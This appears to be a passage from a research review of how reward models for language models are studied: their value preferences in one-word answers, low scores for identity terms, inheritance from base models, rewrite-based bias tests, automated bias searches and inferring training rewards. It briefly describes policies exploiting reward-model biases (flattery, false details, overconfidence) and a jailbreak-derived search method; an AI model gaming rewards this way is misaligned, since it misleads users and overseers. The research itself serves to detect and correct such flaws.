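Christian and colleagues also looked at how scores vary with a word's emotional tone, using words that experts had rated from very negative to very positive. For the "greatest thing" question, positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten models the scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. These models distinguish more sharply between "nice" and "wonderful" than between "bad" and "horrific". For the "worst thing ever" question, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

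People similarly pay more attention to good features when deciding which option to accept and to bad features when deciding which to reject. Annotators normally choose the better of two responses, so Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to make fine distinctions among good answers but only coarse ones among bad answers. That would be a drawback for safety, where distinctions among bad answers matter most. The study didn't test this by asking annotators to choose the worse response.

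The rankings for "best" and "worst" were also not simply opposites. Many tokens scored poorly for both, especially fragments of code. A few scored well for both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This held for all ten models with the "best" question, eight with "greatest" and seven with "worst". But positive words are more common in English, so part of the effect could come from tone. After the researchers controlled for tone, the evidence was strongest for "worst", where the effect remained in eight models, compared with five for "greatest" and two for "best". A reward model has no obvious reason to prefer common words, and Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base model, which learned to give common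 words higher probabilities.

### Comparison with human rankings

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items from Wikipedia they rank higher. The site uses the Elo system to combine these choices into one ranking. The dataset contained about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. The reward models scored each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

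The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. At 0.29, a model and the human ranking agree on about 65 per cent of pairs. Agreement was lower still within the items that people ranked highest (0.19 for the top 100) and lowest (0.08 for the bottom 100). Some of the largest differences follow a pattern:

| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the models |
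|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The models favoured feelings and ideals such as hope and happiness over nature, technology and sex. Christian and colleagues suggest this could be because the models learn about value only from text, without a body or senses.

The human ranking is a weak standard, though. The raters were volunteers who visited a website and are unlikely to represent any wider population. The researchers had no information about individual users, so they couldn't reweight the results by age, country or any other trait. People who enjoy ranking Wikipedia topics might also be more likely to put the universe first. The raters saw pictures, had no particular reason to answer carefully, and answered a slightly different question from the one given to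 the models. Coverage was also uneven, with "Evolution" appearing in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in only 6.

A τ of 0.29 therefore doesn't show how far reward models are from human values in general. Disagreement between the models is more informative because it doesn't depend on the raters. If two reward models order 22 per cent of pairs differently, then on each of those pairs at least one of them must differ from any given human ranking.

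The choice of human group also matters in more controlled comparisons. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different demographic groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Using prompts to steer the scores toward a particular group's preferences was not enough to overcome these problems.

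### Words that name identity groups

Like "Black people," other terms for minority groups ranked low. In the search over all tokens, the small Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" nearly its lowest score, and the small Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom. A separate search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" as an answer to both the question about the greatest thing ever and the one about the worst.

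Most people would want "Jews" to score low as an answer to the second question. But the word also scored low as an answer to the first, which suggests that the reward model penalises any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training may be responsible. If groups are mentioned mostly in hateful responses that annotators reject, a reward model can learn to penalise the words instead of the hatred. Hate speech classifiers have made the same mistake with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". The explanation is plausible, but the study did not trace the low scores to particular training examples.

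A policy trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups even where mentioning them would be harmless or useful. One-word scores can't show whether it would, or whether the reward model favours stereotypes when it scores complete sentences.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran such tests on 27 models and studied five in depth, including two of the ten from the token search. One test gave each model a short context with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Leading models tended to prefer the continuation that contradicted the stereotype when it concerned race or religion, but the one that matched it when it concerned gender or occupation. These opposite tendencies can cancel out in an overall score, making a model look neutral. A model can therefore give the name of a racial group a low score and still prefer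 sentences that contradict racial stereotypes.

The study also shows how much results can depend on a test's format. Five reward models identified the more pleasant of two situations with near-chance accuracy when the prompt was a fixed general question, but with 69 to 79 per cent accuracy when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. Claims about a model's values therefore need evidence from several prompts, especially when the answers are single words.

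Other researchers have changed only the identity of the speaker or the user in a text. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes adding a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical responses. These additions can change which response a reward model prefers.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, instead changed race or gender in the user's prompt. A reward model from the developer Skywork gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant bonus for one prompt might do little harm, because GRPO, a popular training method, compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so the bonus cancels out. But the bonus was larger for responses that a language model had written for the white and male prompts, and this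 extra part doesn't cancel because it changes which responses score best under a given prompt. The effect of identity on scores therefore isn't limited to one-word answers, although the token search tested identity in the answer rather than in the prompt.

### Agency and communion

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues returned to the contrast between "love" and "freedom" and measured it with a dictionary from psychology. The dictionary lists words related to agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion, or relationships with others ("family", "friends", "love"). It builds on earlier research that found recommendation letters described women more in terms of communion and less in terms of agency than they described men.

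They scored 263 of these words with the same ten reward models. They also varied the question by combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three phrases ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of requesting one word. This gave 27 positive prompts, and they wrote 27 negative ones the same way.

For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts. This rules out the simpler explanation that Llama-based models merely found agency words more natural as answers, because they would then have ranked those words higher for the negative prompts too.

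The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61 per cent of the time. The groups overlap a great deal, although their averages clearly differ.

The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy learns to maximise the score. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top ten still included more communion words than agency words.

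A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were the same for both kinds of prompt, so they may reflect how highly a model ranks certain words in general rather than what it treats as good.

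### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they started from should show them too. Christian and colleagues tested this with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists, all found in both models' vocabularies, by the probability each model gave them as an answer.

Llama again ranked agency words higher for the positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the differences reversed for the negative prompts. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow requests, and the pretrained versions from before that stage, so instruction tuning can't be the only source of the difference. The study does not identify which texts or training choices produced it.

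The researchers then looked for the largest differences between the two models across all shared tokens, not only those in the dictionary. The implicit reward offers a natural measure, since the log ratio of two models' probabilities can be read as the reward that would turn one model into the other. In practice, the log ratio is often largest for tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models:

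mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

Here p is the token's probability under the first model and q is its probability under the second. The table shows the effect of the weighting on a plausible answer and a junk token:

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Mixture-weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Junk token | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 6.91 | 0.0000035 |

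The plain log ratio ranks the junk token far above the plausible answer because the token is a thousand times more probable under the second model than under the first, even though both models would almost never write it. The weighting reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing and leaves the plausible answer with a substantial score.

To check that the measure can detect a real change in values, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared it with the original on prompts left out of training. When the prompt had the same format as in training, the mixture-weighted log-ratio and several alternatives placed all ten words in their top ten. With a different format, only the version weighted by the second model's probability alone did as well as the mixture. The researchers preferred the mixture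 because swapping the two models only reverses the sign of every score, so the same list can be read in both directions.

The test shows that the measure detects a strong preference that someone deliberately trained into a model. Subtler differences may be harder to detect. A drawback of the weighting is that the score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. The weighted score is better understood as a list of the answers on which two models differ most visibly.

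For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest in the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. Nobody had selected these words in advance, so the contrast between agency and communion may be among the largest differences between these models on this question. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion.

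The gap generally grew with model size. When the researchers compared the same Llama model with the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29. Because the Llama model stayed the same, the rise means that the larger Gemma models gave "Freedom" less probability. This could mean that larger models have stronger values, or that they put more probability on their top answer to any question, which would raise the score in the same way.

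### Training with the preference data held fixed

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from a Skywork dataset, and others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on each copy.

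With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same until the end. The models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

The amount of data mattered more than its source. The gap shrank with more pairs, and Christian and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 or more were needed to mitigate it. This is encouraging for developers who have that much data, but three findings limit the result.

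First, the result did not extend to a third base model. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than those based on Gemma. With the Skywork data, the difference between Qwen and the others had not narrowed after training on 106,000 pairs, and may have grown.

Second, some reward models from another research group still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the base model's preferences. The small models that favoured "love" and "freedom" in the 2025 study belong to the same family, so the contrast between them may be sharper than it would be with ordinary training. A large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the base model's influence disappears, though we can't tell from these models how long it would last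 under the standard method.

Third, the experiments followed only one pair of values, and Christian and colleagues point out that removing many inherited differences at once might take more data. On the other hand, their runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. This may have kept the reward models closer to their base models than full training would, so 100,000 pairs should not be treated as a general threshold.

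Despite these limits, the runs used identical preference data and settings, so the remaining difference must come from the base models. A comparison of public models could not establish this. The base models also differ in size, architecture and vocabulary, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those factors from the effects of the text the models learned from, but a developer choosing a base model gets all of them together.

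Research on policies is consistent with this. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) reports that Qwen and Llama still balanced being informative and being kind differently after training on the same feedback.

### How far one-word answers generalise

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and the responses used to train a policy are usually much longer. A reward model might have odd preferences among single words but sensible ones among full answers. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this possible limitation in both studies and offer two kinds of evidence against it.

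One limitation is the narrow range of prompts. The result held on average across 54 versions of the question, so it doesn't depend on the word "greatest" or on a particular request for brevity. But all 54 ask for the best or worst thing in general, so they provide little evidence about other topics. For example, someone who asks whether to take a job in another city might get an answer that gives more weight to ambition or to family, and none of the prompts tests for that.

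The other is a search for longer answers. Since nobody can score every possible sentence, the 2025 study used an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which researchers first developed to find prompts that break a chatbot's safety training. The algorithm starts with any string of tokens and calculates which replacements are likely to raise the score. It tests some of these, keeps the best one and repeats. It can also search for the lowest score, but it isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum or minimum.

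Some results matched the one-word search. High-scoring answers to the "best thing" question mentioned love and bliss, and strings of code scored very low. One of the highest-scoring answers began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and later praised "authentic Love". It scored 9.68, while the best single token had scored 4.56 on the similar "greatest thing" question. Answers that called the question subjective also scored well, especially when the question was about the worst thing ever.

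These searches show that the reward model still scores certain words highly when they appear in longer strings. They don't support the more important claim about base models, because the researchers ran them only on the small Gemma-based reward model. Testing whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer strings would require running the same search on at least one Llama-based model. The resulting strings are also ungrammatical, so a policy kept close to a fluent reference model would be unlikely to write them.

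A more direct test would use the reward models from the controlled runs to score ordinary answers that differ in their emphasis on agency or communion. The 2026 studies of longer responses measure other things, but they help show how much the base model might matter.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to realistic prompts and calculated how probable each response was under ten language models. A response counted as typical of one model if that model gave it a higher probability than the others did. They then correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Style therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in score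 rankings on average, and up to 16 per cent.

This shows that full-length responses can gain or lose reward for resembling a particular model's writing. It isn't clear evidence of inheritance, since a reward model could also learn these preferences from model-written training responses, as Fein and colleagues propose. They also cite earlier work on RewardBench 2 in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher.

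The results on flattery allow a rough comparison of the effects of the base model and later training. Fein and colleagues measured how often a reward model preferred a wrong answer after the user had suggested it, using only questions that the model otherwise got right. Two of Skywork's reward models had about 8 billion parameters and the same training pipeline but different bases. The one based on Qwen preferred the user's wrong answer 24 per cent of the time, and the one based on Llama did so 31 per cent of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, also based on Llama 3.1 8B but trained differently, did so 58 per cent of the time. The questions differed slightly between models because of the filtering, but the training pipeline appears to have affected this kind of bias considerably more than the base model did.

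## Finding which features of a response change its score

One-word answers reveal broad tendencies, but developers also need to know which features of an ordinary response raise or lower its score. The simplest test is to look for features that high-scoring responses share. A stronger test is to change one feature and score the response again.

### Regressing scores on labelled features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied the simple approach to the 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF. They compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarisation, and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text had each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were target features, the values that the training should teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features,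 such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident.

They then fitted a linear regression:

score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error.

Each f is 1 if the text has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α differs from pair to pair, which removes the effect of the prompt. Each β is a feature imprint, the difference in score between texts with and without the feature when their other labelled features are the same.

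The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the one also trained on HH-RLHF, a substantial change given that scores in both models spanned about 14 points. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF seems to have taught the intended values, although the reward model still favoured eloquent answers.

Revel and colleagues also define alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response annotators rejected. It fell from 43 per cent in the first model to 26 per cent in the second. The second model corrected the first one's mistakes on 26 per cent of all pairs, but misordered another 8 per cent that the first had ordered correctly.

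The labels may be partly to blame, although the term suggests that the reward model is at fault. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73 per cent of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the annotators on 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models ordered correctly, but on only 34 per cent of those that both got wrong, so some of those labels may be mistakes. The models could also share a bias from similar pretraining text, which Revel and colleagues couldn't check. The imprints also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and other language models labelled some features differently.

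### Why correlation misleads

A regression can control only for the features included in it. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will still give negative reviews lower scores, and a regression without a label for typos will make it look as if the model rewards positive sentiment. Researchers could add typos to the regression, but they can't include everything that might vary.

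Counterfactual rewrites avoid this problem by changing one property of a response and keeping the rest as similar as possible. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It used 15 attributes chosen in advance, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each pair of responses that a reward model had ranked, GPT-4o took one attribute at a time and rewrote the winning response to be worse on it and the losing response to be better. An attribute counted as strongly relevant if its rewrite reversed the ranking.

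For 80 per cent of test pairs from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and 69 per cent from its harmlessness data, the method found rewrites of each response that reversed the ranking. The figure was only 33 per cent on HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness data. Rewrites that made responses more harmful or less sensitive were among those that most often reversed that model's rankings, which supports the method. Strangely, the same model gave a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights a higher score when it was rewritten to be rude to the user.

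Whether a ranking reverses also depends on how close the two scores were to begin with, so a tiny drop can have more effect on the ranking than a large one. The average change in score is therefore a better measure of how much an attribute matters.

### Rewriting twice

A language model told to change one feature of a response often changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. The reward model scored one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, which made the reward model appear to penalize initial vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

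RATE therefore compares two rewrites and leaves out the original. For a response y that lacks the feature, the estimate is

effect = r(add(y)) − r(remove(add(y))).

For a response that has the feature, the rewriter removes it first and then puts it back. The difference in score between these two rewrites, averaged over many responses, gives the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if a given side effect changes the score by the same amount whatever else is in the response.

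The first condition matters when a rewrite for politeness also makes the answer longer. For example, a reward model might give 0.02 points per word and 0.3 points for politeness. A blunt answer has 40 words, and the polite rewrite has 60. The table shows two ways the second rewrite might turn out.

| Version | Rewriter always writes about 60 words | Rewriter cuts words along with the politeness |
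|---|---|---|
| Blunt original | 40 words, score 0.8 | 40 words, score 0.8 |
| Polite rewrite | 60 words, score 1.5 | 60 words, score 1.5 |
| Rewritten to be blunt again | 60 words, score 1.2 | 45 words, score 0.9 |
| Estimate from one rewrite | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Estimate from two rewrites | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the second rewrite recovers the true effect of 0.3. In the second case, most of the error remains because the rewriter adds and removes the extra words along with the polite phrases. Double rewriting can't separate two features that the rewriter always changes together. Researchers would have to ask for a polite answer of the same length, or accept that politeness takes extra words and count those words as part of politeness.

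For several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench at the time, RATE found much smaller effects of length and complexity than a simple comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias reported in reward models may come from the way researchers measured it.

### Tests for length, flattery and similar biases

Rewrites show what a reward model prefers, but judging whether that preference is a mistake requires a comparison with people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used double rewriting to make pairs that differed mainly in one of these features. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which response counted as better.

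Four reward models trained on Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The models did worse than guessing on jargon and vagueness, but disagreed on only about 15 per cent of pairs for lists. They chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the high rate alone does not show a severe bias.

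Flattery shows why researchers need both numbers. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with people on about 40 per cent of individual pairs, so similar overall rates can hide many disagreements about when flattery is welcome. The problem was more obvious in language models acting as judges, which chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

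Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of the Skywork data, annotators preferred the response with lists 65.5 per cent of the time when only one response used them, and the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one used it. Training seems to have magnified this slight preference for jargon into a strong one.

The direction of a bias can also differ between reward models. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length using school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one, first with a correct answer of about 170 words and then with a padded version of about 480 words. An older OpenAssistant model did better with the padded version. Several newer models did worse, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. The developers of these newer models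 had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, which may have made the models biased against them.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. A small penalty might be reasonable for a hedged correct answer, but the models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

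### Searching for unknown biases

Each of these tests starts with a bias that somebody already suspects. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead used language models to suggest possible biases. They call a feature a bias if adding it raises the average score but a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it.

First, a language model reads sampled responses and their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. A second model adds each feature to some responses and removes it from others to measure its effect on the score. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the process. The surviving features must then pass the same test on new prompts, with rewrites by models from three companies.

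Wang and colleagues applied this to a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. They used prompts on 20 topics and found 17 candidates, 10 of which passed the final test. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. A typo in one sampled response led the search to it. The search first tested spelling errors, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it further, and then extra spaces, which raised it.

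The search found a more worrying bias on questions about events that never happened, where the reward model favoured answers quoting a named official without a source. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem, so they tested false details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with false details only 16 per cent of the time.

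Some preferences depended on the topic, so an average over all prompts can miss them. Lists made almost no difference to the score across a broad mixture of prompts, but they added 2.30 points when the user asked for a how-to guide.

The results also depend on the judge's standards. One of the ten confirmed biases was a preference for responses that suggest a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which some developers might want a model to do. The search can miss features that appear in none of the sampled responses, and a policy might never exploit some of the biases the search finds, such as the preference for three spaces.

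*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model to search for its own failures. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distils a reward model into readable rubrics.

### Training a model to explain the scores

Rewriting every response for every attribute is slow. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read a prompt and two responses and explain why one scored higher. The explanations are open-ended descriptions of behaviour, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

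The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several candidate explanations for each of about 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each explanation with two edits. One edit adds the behaviour the explanation describes to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. To keep the edits small, the editing model first finds short phrases that show the behaviour and makes its changes around them.

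Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for DPO, and an equal number of the others become the rejected examples. The explainer therefore learns from preference pairs too, but the reward model's scores replace human labels. Once trained, it can explain a new pair without rewriting.

He and colleagues tested this on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B's explanations passed when the reward model was FsfairX, which is based on Llama 3.

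| Source of the explanations | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Explainer after DPO | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

The reward model's feedback clearly helped, since the explainer went from slightly worse than its teacher to considerably better. But about half of its explanations still failed, even though this was the best of nine combinations of reward model and explainer. The other eight had pass rates of 38 to 45 per cent. A reader who hasn't run the tests should assume that any one explanation is about as likely to be wrong as right.

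The test is also lenient, because it counts any change in the expected direction, however small. If edits raised or lowered scores at random, and the two results were independent, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests. The low figure for contrastive explanations also calls for some caution, because Jiang and colleagues designed their method to find changes that reverse a ranking, and its 15 attributes are much broader than the behaviours the explainer describes.

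Passing both tests doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because an edit can also change other features of the response. In one example, the user asked why waves are always on land, and the lower-scoring answer ended with an irrelevant question about whether the moon has water waves. To test the explanation "Invites the user to specify the type of wave", the editing model replaced that question with one about which kind of wave the user meant, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar invitation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by only 0.31, so much of the rise may have come from removing the irrelevant question. Judge models gave the edits an average rating above 9 out of 10, so high ratings don't rule out this problem. The method also doesn't use double rewriting to correct for it.

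He and colleagues also combined the explanations for 100 pairs into a list of 15 general preferences of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The list includes a preference for plain answers with little commentary and another for extra explanation that adds little information. As with written principles, the list doesn't show which preference takes priority when two conflict.

### Retraining against a bias

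Rewrites can also provide training data for correcting a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given bias, asked GPT-4o to add the bias to the rejected response, and trained the reward models on the resulting pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, but disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The models had already chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training them to avoid both overcorrected them.

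He and colleagues used their explainer to choose what to correct. They looked for explanations that passed both tests in pairs where the reward model disagreed with human annotators. For RM-Mistral-7B, they found six suspect behaviours, including padding, repeating the user's details back to them and sounding more decisive than the evidence allows. They had GPT-4o insert such behaviours into rejected responses, then used a second check to keep only the pairs in which the preferred response was still better. This left between 528 and 811 new pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with the same number of ordinary pairs.

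They compared the results with those of reward models given the same amount of extra training data, all of it ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether a model resists superficially attractive answers.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
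| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted data helped in every case, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data produced most of the gain for the two older models. The Skywork model started from higher scores and barely improved. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose or fell by less than 2 points.

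These benchmarks use fixed responses, whereas a policy in training writes new ones and may find another weakness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) using a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without the penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

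Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a fix removed a bias or moved it to another feature. This holds even if the test's designers know the true quality of every response. Of 30 published works on correcting biases, none reported enough evidence to tell which had happened. The researchers recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then checking whether the answers have changed in length, confidence, flattery or correctness.

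## Inferring the training objective from a model's behaviour

The tests in the previous section require querying the reward model. Developers often keep their reward models private, so outsiders can usually study only the trained language model. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. For a language model, the behaviour is the responses it writes, and the aim is to find out what its training rewarded.

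### Many rewards for one behaviour

The central difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged. The numerator and Z(x) both grow by the factor exp(c(x)/β), which cancels:

π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β) / (Z(x) · exp(c(x)/β)) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In the earlier example, rewards of 0 and 2 gave two responses probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Rewards of 100 and 102 would give the same probabilities. We also can't determine the scale of the reward without knowing β, because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. For example, rewards of 0 and 20 with β = 10 produce the same policy.

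These ambiguities are fairly harmless because they never change which of two responses to a prompt has the higher reward. A more serious ambiguity arises when the agent makes mistakes.

### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose a chatbot often agrees with users who are wrong. Its training may have rewarded agreement, or it may have rewarded accuracy and failed to teach it. Collecting more conversations may not reveal which happened, because both explanations can fit all of them.

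In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and errors. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always returns π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

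Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't reveal what an agent wants, because some absurd explanations are very simple. The agent might want nothing and behave this way regardless, or it might perfectly maximise a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else. It might also have the opposite reward and always choose the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They argue that these three are about as short as any explanation can be, and that a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is longer. Reversing the sign of the reward in that account, and adjusting the planner (the part that turns rewards into actions) to match, gives an explanation of similar length in which the person wants the opposite. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language,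 a term nobody has defined precisely.

Inferring an agent's preferences requires assumptions about the agent that can't be derived from its behaviour. Language models are an easier case than people, because their developers know the training algorithm. An auditor can assume that training came close to the KL-regularised optimum, which amounts to choosing a planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless. But if training stopped early or had quirks, an auditor who makes this assumption will attribute the effects to the reward.

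### Comparing a model before and after training

Computing the implicit reward requires a model's response probabilities from before and after training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only samples of text from the two models. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the original. A new reward network R then learns to pick out the trained model's response, with

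P(response i came from the trained model) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ)).

The same two-response example shows why this recovers a reward. Before training, responses A and B had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and afterwards they had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Suppose we draw one response from each model and get one A and one B. The chance that B came from the trained model is

(0.65 × 0.8) / (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88.

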